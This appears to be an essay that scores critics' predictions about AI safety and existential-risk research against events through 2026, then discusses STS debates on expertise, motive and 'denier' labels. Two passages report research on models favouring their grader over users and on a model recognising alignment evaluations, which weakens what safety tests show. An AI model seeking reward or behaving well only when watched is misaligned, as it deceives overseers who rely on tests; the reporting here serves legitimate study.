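Critics of existential-risk research and AI safety have also made claims about the future, and five of these claims can be checked against events since 2022. The critics warned that dependence on a few donors was dangerous, that talk of safety would serve AI companies, and that fear of extinction would dominate policy. They also held that claims about AI's abilities were largely hype and that nobody could test the fear of losing control of AI.

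### Which claims count

It is easy to find someone who seems to have predicted an event after it happens, so a claim should count only if its author published it before the outcome and some outcome would have shown it to be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' criticism of the FTX Future Fund doesn't count, because it appeared in 2024, more than a year after the fund closed. STS scholars also often make statements about what ought to happen, which don't count because no event could prove them wrong. For example, in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) argued that AI is too important to leave to technology companies. He disagreed with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who had said that people outside the industry cannot understand what AI makes possible.

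The critics also rarely give probabilities. Forecasting contests can score a prediction as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A claim that something "risks" happening gives no probability to score, so the verdicts below are rough and in words. Anyone selecting claims in December 2026 also knows how they turned out, so the selection is less reliable than a list drawn up in 2022 would have been.

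Bareis and colleagues' review and Nafus's essay come from STS and technology assessment. The other sources in the table come from allied critics. Cremer and Kemp worked inside existential-risk research. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) answered the one-sentence warning about extinction on the day the warning appeared. Chen wrote *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) as policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects.

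| Claim | Critic | What would have refuted it | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a few rich donors is dangerous | Cremer and Kemp, December 2021 (allied) | A large donor fails and the grantees hardly suffer | FTX collapsed and left grants unpaid | Partly borne out |
| The rules AI companies ask for will entrench them | Lazar and colleagues, May 2023 (allied) | Such rules pass and help smaller rivals catch up | The companies grew enormously, but few such rules passed | Undecided |
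| "AI safety" will reduce policy to bureaucracy | Chen, November 2023 (allied) | Safety laws set firm limits on the companies | California chose reporting rules; Congress has stronger bills but no law | Partly borne out |
| Fear of extinction is becoming locked into policy | Bareis and colleagues, January 2026 (STS) | Governments ignore or reverse it at little cost | The US had reversed course in 2025 and still had no federal law | Failed in the US |
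| Much of AI is a con, and the bubble will soon burst | Nafus, March 2026 (STS) | AI solves hard problems that outsiders can check; the boom lasts | AI did so, but its economic gains remain small | Failed on abilities, undecided on the boom |
| Nobody can prove or disprove loss of control | Bareis and colleagues, January 2026 (STS) | Experiments give evidence for or against it | Researchers measured some of the steps, but not the outcome | Partly borne out |

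### Donors and the collapse of FTX

In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp published a forum post about the response to *Democratising Risk*. More than 20 reviewers had commented on the paper, which was by then in its 28th version. Some senior scholars had told them privately that researchers who criticised the field's central figures could lose their funding. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, but they wrote that letting a few wealthy donors direct a field was "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". They wanted organisations to depend less on technology billionaires. Several grantmakers replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and one offered to fund more of it.

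Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened about two months later. According to Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, it was to give away $1 billion at $100 million a year. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a Reuters report, describes university researchers who never received their money and others trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

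The loss was large for a small movement. *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, a forum post from that month, estimated that effective altruism had relied on two sources for about 85% of its funding, and that their value depended on two or three volatile assets.

FTX's collapse showed that depending on a few donors was dangerous, and an organisation that had followed Cremer and Kemp's advice would have lost less. The field had left a gap in its planning even by its own standards, since longtermists have as much reason as anyone to want research to survive a donor's bankruptcy. But Cremer and Kemp mainly feared that donors would shape what researchers thought. The collapse hurt grantees because FTX stopped paying them, which doesn't show that its money had distorted anyone's conclusions.

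Funding has since become less concentrated, at least by the estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main funders. Its best guess is that Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave in 2025, or more than 70%. It expects Coefficient to supply $1 billion of about $1.8 billion in 2026, or 56%, although some of the money may be counted twice. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of what Coefficient has given away came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient is trying to rely less on them, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors.

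Many of the new donors, however, have fortunes in AI companies. The technology news site TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, and concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares crashed, several donors would lose money at once, so the field has gained less financial security than the number of donors suggests. The risk of clawbacks is smaller than it was with FTX. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, points out in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nobody would claw back gifts from honestly earned shares, even after a crash.

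### Do warnings of extinction help AI companies?

Lazar and colleagues wrote that the industry leaders who signed the extinction warning had asked for regulations that "would further cement their power". They distrusted people who wanted both to profit from bringing fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters". Peta Masters, a computer scientist quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), also thought the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists.

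Companies that warn about AI have prospered. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the sale raised about $81 billion and that the company ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. A company can therefore warn people about its product without scaring off investors, but the sale is not evidence that the warnings attracted them. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Growth like that would appeal to investors even without warnings about extinction.

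The companies' leaders have also called for slower AI development, which seems unlikely to help them sell more AI. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety.

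Both sides can cite the lawsuit as evidence. A slowdown would cost each company sales, which suggests that its leaders mean what they say. But a slowdown that bound every company could also protect those already ahead, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. The subscribers have only made an allegation, and no company has yet had to give up a lead for the sake of safety.

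Lazar and colleagues' claim is easier to test if it concerns actual rules. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its burden would have fallen mainly on the largest companies. OpenAI opposed it, although Sam Altman had signed the extinction warning. Anthropic asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A critic could take OpenAI's opposition as proof that its warnings were insincere, and Anthropic's qualified support as proof that it wanted to burden its rivals. Because both responses can be made to fit the claim, it is a weak prediction.

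A stricter version of the prediction would be wrong if a rule the leading companies had asked for became law and smaller rivals then caught up. In 2025 California passed a milder law, which Anthropic endorsed. Its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, but it is too new to tell who gains from it.

Not all of the industry's most powerful people encourage fear of extinction by AI, either. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense". If warnings of extinction were simply good for business, one would expect him to encourage them.

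The critics may get better evidence from Anthropic's new wealth. In March 2026, Transformer reported that its seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that each held about 1.8% of a company then worth $380 billion. At $1.75 trillion, the same stakes would make the pledges worth:

7 × 0.8 × 0.018 × $1.75 trillion ≈ $176 billion

The true figure is somewhat lower, because new shares dilute existing stakes. Some of this money could go to the organisations that judge whether Anthropic's models are safe. METR, which tests AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, but the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Anthropic had also given $20 million to a group that backs political candidates who support AI safety rules. Who funds an outside evaluator matters to anyone who relies on its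 evaluations, whatever they think about extinction.

### Bletchley, California and Congress

On 30 October 2023, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks and had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). In a fuller extract published by Ekklesia, they added that the systems in question came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

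The organisers had already published the agenda, so this was more a description than a prediction, and it was about half right. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, four of which dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and AI's integration into society. Present harms and loss of control each had a small place. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), civil society groups that did attend asked governments to regulate well-established harms first.

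Chen made a bolder claim two weeks after the summit, drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s, the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence" by mobs. Murakawa argues that this wording made violence by the state look lawful, and that reformers ended up modernising the police instead of restraining them. Chen feared that the slogan of AI safety would similarly produce "standards here, reporting requirements there" and leave surveillance and the treatment of workers untouched.

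California's next steps fit the first half of that fear. The legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models and exposed them to lawsuits over certain disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed the milder law, which is very similar to what Chen had described. It mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

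But he blamed the language of safety for weakening policy, whereas in California the people who used that language wanted the stronger bill and its opponents weakened it. There is also no sign that the legislature would have done more about surveillance or working conditions if nobody had mentioned extinction.

In January 2026, Bareis and colleagues claimed that the story of catastrophic AI was "creating political lock-in effects", meaning that early decisions would be hard to undo. Their most striking example was the alliance between Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who had called AI our biggest existential threat. Yet on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on safe AI, and that June his administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. By the time the article appeared, the United States had already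 undone much of the policy that Bareis and colleagues said was becoming locked in.

Others noticed that the warnings were achieving little. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, wrote that the 2023 letter asking for a pause "ultimately did nothing to slow AI's momentum". By March 2026, the host of a podcast described in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) was describing the alarm as a passing phase, saying "we just stopped talking about the end of the world."

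That was premature, because by December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. None is law. Passing one would show that lock-in is possible. It would also count against Chen, because the power to block a model is much more than a reporting requirement.

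The charges that warnings "distract" people and that fear has "captured" policy both depend on how large the danger is. People do not say that fear of fire has captured the building code, because they accept that fire is dangerous. Events since 2023 can show how much influence the warnings had, but not how much they should have had.

Cremer and Kemp predicted something more drastic in their 2024 chapter: "If the perceived threat is human extinction, then the measures could be extreme." They mention that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, with its sweeping police powers, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. After three and a half years of warnings about extinction from AI, the country has not yet passed even an ordinary federal law on the subject. This is only partly reassuring, because the Patriot Act followed an attack that everyone had seen, and no AI disaster on that scale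 has happened.

### Hype, proofs and productivity

Nafus treated many aspects of AI as a con, and in March 2026 she suggested that scholars use "the approaching burst of the AI bubble" to interest policymakers and funders in other subjects. Her position is milder than saying that AI is mostly hype, and she did not deny that the systems exist and do things. A con could mean that AI cannot do what its makers say, or that the people paying for it will not get their money's worth.

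The evidence since March is heavily against the claim that AI lacks the abilities its makers advertise. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check, so the figure is weaker evidence about jobs where success is a matter of opinion.

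Mathematics provides stronger evidence because its results are hard to oversell. In November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, certified the result. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, confirmed in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had understood the argument. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month, after more than 160 years of attempts on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A sociologist can still ask why these problems became the test of intelligence, but the answer doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

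These results matter to forecasters whatever their values. Carlsmith put the chance that people could build highly capable AI systems by 2070 at 65%. Anyone who chose a much lower figure because AI seemed to be a marketing exercise should now raise their estimate. Bareis and colleagues were right to discount victories at chess and Go, but their objection applies much less to open-ended research.

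The critics have a better case if a con means that buyers will be disappointed, because companies that promised a transformed economy have not yet delivered one. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman found the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, but through their construction rather than their use.

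Weak gains would also be normal early in the life of a useful technology. American factories began using electricity in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. In 2026, nobody can yet tell from the productivity figures whether AI is following the same pattern or disappointing its buyers. If output per worker is still growing at its old rate several years after models can complete tasks that take a person a week, the critics will deserve more credit than they do now.

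The bubble has not burst. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the flotation, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Nafus gave no date for her prediction, so nine months without a crash does not refute it. Even a crash would reveal little about what AI can do. Britain's railways kept running after railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s and ruined many investors.

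### Can researchers test the fear of losing control?

Bareis and colleagues wrote that the literature on AI's existential risks describes futures that "can neither be proven or disproven" and that people can judge only by their plausibility. In a 2023 Noema essay, Richards and colleagues went further, calling extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". These views are in tension, because it is hard to see how anyone could know that a future was extremely unlikely if no evidence could bear on it.

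Researchers have since found evidence on some of the steps. One fear is that training will teach AI systems to please whoever grades their work instead of doing what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took copies of one model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

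If the later copies had sided more with the users, this experiment would have been evidence against the fear. It bears on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power. It falls far short of showing that a machine would seize power, because pleasing a grader can be harmless and the researchers chose both the beliefs and the situation.

Another long-standing fear is that a model will behave well only while it is being watched. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in one of its tests, a new model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

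The result also gives Bareis and colleagues some support, because it makes a good score harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do serious harm in ordinary use. Suppose too that a harmful model passes a safety test only when it recognises the test, and that a harmless one always passes. If *r* is the chance that a harmful model recognises the test, then after a pass the chance that the model is harmful is:

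0.1*r* ÷ (0.1*r* + 0.9)

If *r* is 20%, a pass reduces the 10% to 2.2%, but if *r* is 96%, a pass reduces it only to 9.6% and so provides almost no evidence of safety. A model may raise the possibility that it is being tested without exploiting it, and a model that suspected a test everywhere might behave well everywhere. Still, it is now easier to show through safety tests that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

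Cremer and Kemp put the objection better in 2024. They complained that fears about AI depended on speculation and "yet-to-be-verified assumptions", a phrase that allowed for later verification. This was fair, and experimenters have since begun to test those assumptions. Bareis and colleagues were right about the final outcome, since no laboratory can run an experiment on human extinction, but they were wrong to extend the objection to the whole discussion. A theory about a future event can also make claims about the present, and researchers can check those.

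### Two predictions by AI safety researchers

The same rules apply to the people the critics criticised. Jacobin reported that Amodei, who had worked on AI safety before he founded Anthropic, told a Senate committee in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk of AI enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026. His prediction would have failed if careful tests had shown by then that AI helped a would-be attacker no more than a search engine did.

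Amodei's prediction of a "substantial risk" of large AI-assisted biological attacks was partly borne out. In May 2025, Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. Yet no such attack is publicly known, and taking precautions does not show that they were necessary. Amodei also leads Anthropic, so its judgement is not independent evidence for his prediction. Like many of the critics' warnings, the prediction is hard to test, because the absence of an attack does not show that there was no substantial risk.

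METR made a prediction that is easier to mark, because it had numbers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), its researchers found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they projected this trend forward. They noted that progress in 2024 had been faster and that the projection might therefore be too slow. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a doubling every seven months implies a horizon by November 2026, 20 months later, of:

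1 hour × 2^(20 ÷ 7) ≈ 7.2 hours

METR's figure that November was up to 27 hours, nearly four times the projected length. The comparison is inexact because METR had changed its tasks, but the new ones were harder, so the change is unlikely to explain the gap. Horizons kept growing exponentially, as projected, but at a faster rate, so this projection was also partly borne out. A government that had planned around it would have expected AI to complete software tasks about one working day long by late 2026, when systems could complete tasks more than three working days long.

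## Does analysing AI risk expertise help people dismiss real risks?

Politicians and companies that want to ignore a danger can ask who paid the experts, who chose them and what they stand to gain, just as an STS scholar would. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who helped found science studies, worried about this in the case of climate change.

### Latour and the lack of certainty

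Latour had read an editorial about Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist who advised politicians to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", even though he seemed to accept that the scientific debate was closing against his side. Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty lies behind established facts. He had meant to free the public from claims that scientists treated as settled too early. Now he asked whether he had been wrong to help invent the field.

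He also noticed that a simplified kind of social criticism resembles a conspiracy theory. Both begin with disbelief and then attribute what people say to powerful hidden forces. Scholars call those forces society or capitalism, while conspiracy theorists imagine a few greedy people.

Latour kept studying how scientists construct facts, but he thought he had been wrong to move away from the facts towards the conditions that made them possible. He wanted critics to get closer to the facts and add to people's knowledge of a thing instead of debunking it.

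Latour pointed to a resemblance, without any evidence that Luntz had learned from STS. The tactic is older than the Strong Programme. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969, seven years before Bloor published his four rules. In *No funeral bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) go back further, to American businesses that distrusted the expert agencies of the New Deal. Campaigning by these businesses led to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which gave opponents of a regulation a way to challenge the government's facts in court. People with money at stake evidently question evidence without needing sociologists to teach them how. But STS might still make their doubts more respectable, or leave STS scholars unable to answer those doubts.

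### Who may decide and who can judge

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff, tried to provide an answer in their 2002 paper on a "third wave" of science studies. First-wave scholars, in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly explained why science succeeded. Second-wave scholars showed that social life influences science everywhere, which justified including more people in technical decisions. According to Collins and Evans, second-wave scholars could not say how far that participation should extend.

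Collins and Evans count people who have worked closely with a problem as experts, whether or not they have degrees. They treat everyone else as citizens, including scientists from other specialties. A sheep farmer could therefore be an expert on Cumbrian grazing when a distinguished chemist was not. Citizens still have a right to help decide what to do, but that right does not make them good judges of the facts.

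Collins and Evans wanted this distinction because politics moves faster than science. A minister has to choose advisers while the experts still disagree, and cannot wait, as a historian can, to see who turns out to be right. Collins and Evans admit that they cannot prove specialists should have the last word on specialist questions, but say this is the kind of society they like. Jasanoff replied in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), and still objected in 2017 that a narrow focus on citizens' technical competence "misses the politics that frames the debate".

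It is hard to say who the specialists on AI risk are. Collins and Evans would look for the "core-set", the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute, often about a dozen people. Physicists can usually agree who belongs to the core-set for gravitational waves. For AI catastrophe, the core-set could be AI safety researchers, many of whom entered the field because they were already worried, or all AI researchers, many of whom have hardly studied the question. The idea works better for narrower questions, such as whether a model can recognise a safety test, because a fairly small group runs those experiments.

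### The 2017 exchange

Donald Trump's first election victory renewed the argument about whether STS had encouraged people to disregard facts. The journal editor Sergio Sismondo denied this in *Post-truth?* (2017). STS scholars say that scientific facts could have been otherwise, but rarely that this would have been easy, since different facts would have needed different equipment, effort and ways of checking.

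Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, replied that propaganda takes a lot of work too. They thought STS had been consistent with "post-truth" politics, whatever its authors intended and whether or not it had any influence. They also asked why STS scholars are horrified when oil and tobacco companies pay scientists to fake a controversy. If science were just another form of politics, they argued, there would be nothing special to object to. They concluded that STS scholars already believed in real expertise and should defend it.

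Erik Baker and Naomi Oreskes, both at Harvard, went further. Oreskes had co-written *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of how a few scientists obscured the evidence on tobacco and global warming. In *It's No Game* (2017), they criticised scholars who treat science as a game with no outside standard for judging its result. They found this view in Bloor, who had compared the "real meaning" of a concept to the "just price" of a commodity. Bloor thought economists were right to scorn the idea of a just price, because the only real price is what people pay.

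Baker and Oreskes argued that scholars who refuse to judge the evidence can complain only that somebody has been left out of the debate. This mostly helps whoever can afford to keep a debate going, such as a lead manufacturer facing poisoned families. One of their examples was Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick who had defended teaching creationism in American schools while claiming to be neutral about whether it was true. Baker and Oreskes wanted STS scholars to accept scientific claims that met standards such as agreement across a research community or support from several independent lines of evidence.

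Fuller's reply, *What are You Playing At?* (2017), accepted much of the charge. He thought STS had helped bring about the post-truth world and should "own" it. He observed that scientists appeal to a consensus most insistently on subjects that cross disciplines and affect policy, and asked on whose authority they do so. That is a fair question to ask about AI risk. But Fuller also called any consensus "a social construction, full stop", which gives a government no way to tell a well-supported consensus from a fashionable mistake.

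Jasanoff and Simmet make a better case that exposing how expertise works can strengthen it. They cite a British poll in which 85% of people wanted politicians to consult professionals and experts on difficult decisions. They argue that people reject particular facts that come with political choices they had no part in. They therefore think governments should explain who produced a fact, what concerns its producers were responding to, and what chance others had to debate it.

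For AI, this would mean publishing forecasts with an account of how the forecasters were recruited. The Forecasting Research Institute did so when it reported how many of its experts had attended effective altruism meetings. A reader who knows this can give the experts' median less weight without dismissing it. Jasanoff and Simmet offer history and a poll, but they don't test whether such openness increases trust. Sometimes it will reduce trust, which would be an improvement if people had trusted the experts too much.

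Questioning experts can make a danger seem greater if those experts have been reassuring people. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, accuses Jack Stilgoe of stoking fears about radiation from mobile phones. Whether or not that is fair to Stilgoe, officials had been telling people that phones were safe, so questioning the officials made phones seem more dangerous. Questioning the scientists who reassured Cumbrian farmers had the same effect. AI safety researchers, like climate scientists, issue warnings, so questioning them makes the danger seem smaller.

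### When the origin of a belief is evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. The American broadcaster Rush Limbaugh committed it. Caudill (2020) recounts in *Expertise in Political Contexts* that Limbaugh read about fraud in psychological research and then told his listeners that science, including climate science, was "totally determined by money".

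Yet it is reasonable to trust a paid witness less than an unpaid one. Probability theory explains how both can be true. When experts warn of a danger, the odds that it is real should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the experts are four times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. Their warning changes the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. A sociologist then shows that the expert group admits only people who are already worried, so it would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning is therefore no longer evidence of danger, and the estimate returns to 5%.

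The probability does not fall below 5%, because the sociologist has removed a reason to believe in the danger without giving a reason to disbelieve in it. To justify a lower figure, a critic would need evidence about AI itself, or evidence that such groups warn more often when there is no danger than when there is one.

Selection, money and a lack of outside checks can bring the two chances closer together. Some findings about AI safety are evidence of such problems, including the field's reliance on a few donors and the lack of independent replications in the ten papers Navaie examined. These findings justify giving less weight to the researchers' word, but not to arguments that readers can check for themselves. Price similarly advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of those people's advice.

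The same calculation applies to reassurance. An investor with billions of dollars in AI companies would have a motive to call AI safe whether or not it was, so their assurance should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

### Andreessen, the "technopanic" and the White House

In an interview reported by Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, the investor Marc Andreessen said he wrote his June 2023 essay against AI fears because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In the essay, published by his firm, a16z, he called the fears a moral panic and divided the people behind them into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The names come from Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. Andreessen thought many AI risk researchers were paid to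 be "doomers".

Andreessen credits the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to economists, although it sounds like the STS interest in who funds AI safety. "Moral panic" comes from sociology, but Stanley Cohen, who made the term famous in 1972 with a book about alarm over British youth gangs, studied crime and deviance rather than science. The term has long since passed into everyday speech.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) was written by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher; Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. It uses a definition of technopanic from Thierer's earlier writing, "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. This definition doesn't require the fear to be mistaken. The outcry after the Bhopal gas leak, which killed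 thousands of people, could count as a technopanic. Showing that there is a technopanic about AI therefore doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

American officials made similar arguments in 2025. At the Paris summit in February, JD Vance said that when a large company asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had made a similar charge against AI companies in 2023. But the economist George Stigler had set out a theory in 1971 of how industries capture their regulators. Vance and Sacks, who had both been venture capitalists, could easily have come across the idea without reading any critic of AI safety.

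Some of the similarity may come from a shared source. Bloor cited the economist Ludwig von Mises on prices. Friedrich Hayek developed Mises's ideas, and Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeals to Hayek on how little central planners can know. People with opposite politics can also reach the same conclusion. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats AGI as central to AI companies' pitch to investors, and the institute wants to restrain those companies.

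The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that STS helped these people dismiss AI risk. Their not crediting STS isn't strong evidence against it either, since politicians seldom say where they got an idea. There is clearer evidence of academic influence in *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against "doomsday" talk. Price notes that the journal had spoken to some of the academics who had publicly dismissed existential risk from AI. Academic criticism thus reached a publication that policymakers read, but nobody has shown that the editorial changed a policy or that the critics got their arguments from STS.

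### Calling doubters "deniers"

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", in language adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. The definition works only if there is a consensus, which the doubters dispute. Andreessen's term "moral panic" also assumes what is in dispute. He says a moral panic is irrational by nature, so anyone who accepts the label has already accepted that the fear is exaggerated.

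Yampolskiy cites industry coalitions and open letters signed by thousands of people as evidence of a consensus. But people can sign a letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. He also quotes a 2009 panel of AI experts who doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and he says that AI safety grew up outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical of it. When sceptics cite that majority, he answers that nobody gets to "vote on reality". This is true, but it means that agreement among AI safety researchers cannot settle the matter either.

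Yampolskiy is more careful in places. He accepts "skepticism" as a reasonable name for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such systems, and he reserves "pure denialism" for people who deny the risks of existing systems. He also admits that he would benefit professionally if AI safety flourished. Elsewhere he calls the legitimacy of the risk from uncontrolled AI "undeniable", and says people doubt it because they don't know the literature, have the wrong specialty or earn a salary that depends on AI. The last explanation mirrors Andreessen's remark about paid doomers. Even if both men are right about the money, they still have to answer the other side's arguments.

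The word "denier" also describes many critics poorly. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, oppose centring the debate on AGI, but they say they take the short-, medium- and long-term risks of powerful AI seriously. A government that dismissed them as deniers would miss useful advice.

Labels can do more lasting damage by discouraging dissent. Yampolskiy repeats a proposal by the risk researcher Seth Baum to "create reputation costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. If honest doubters expect their own reputations to suffer, some will keep quiet, and experts will seem to agree more than they do.

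People can argue without using the label. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six claims from a well-known sceptical article, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Yampolskiy himself sensibly suggests having juries of scientists from outside the field evaluate the evidence for particular claims.

### The comparison with climate science

By the time Latour wrote, climate science met both of Baker and Oreskes's standards. Charles Keeling had begun continuously measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958. Thermometer records went back to the nineteenth century and ice cores went back hundreds of thousands of years, so someone who denied the warming was disputing measurements. Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 scientific papers on climate change for a 2004 article and found none that rejected the view that people were warming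 the planet.

AI risk does not meet these standards. Researchers have measured how quickly AI systems are improving and how some of them misbehave in tests, but they have no record of systems escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The specialists also disagree, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed.

A closer comparison is with climate science in 1979, when a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Scientists could not yet clearly distinguish man-made warming from natural variation. The estimate has held up well, and anyone who insisted on waiting for the measurements would have wasted years. Still, a scientist who doubted the panel in 1979 did not deserve to be called a denier. Climate scientists already knew that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which John Tyndall had shown in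 his laboratory around 1860, whereas AI safety researchers have no comparably certain law from which to predict what a superintelligent machine would do.

Oil companies had an obvious interest in denying climate change, and several paid to spread doubt about it. In the debate over AI risk, people with money at stake are on both sides, so the fact that a speaker profits from AI is little guide to their view.

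Yampolskiy thinks AI could leave less room for error than climate change. He compares a sudden leap to superintelligence with global temperatures rising 100 degrees in a week. If he is right about the speed, nobody will have decades of measurements to consult before deciding how to respond. That is a good reason for governments to take precautions while the evidence is incomplete, without claiming a consensus that does not exist.
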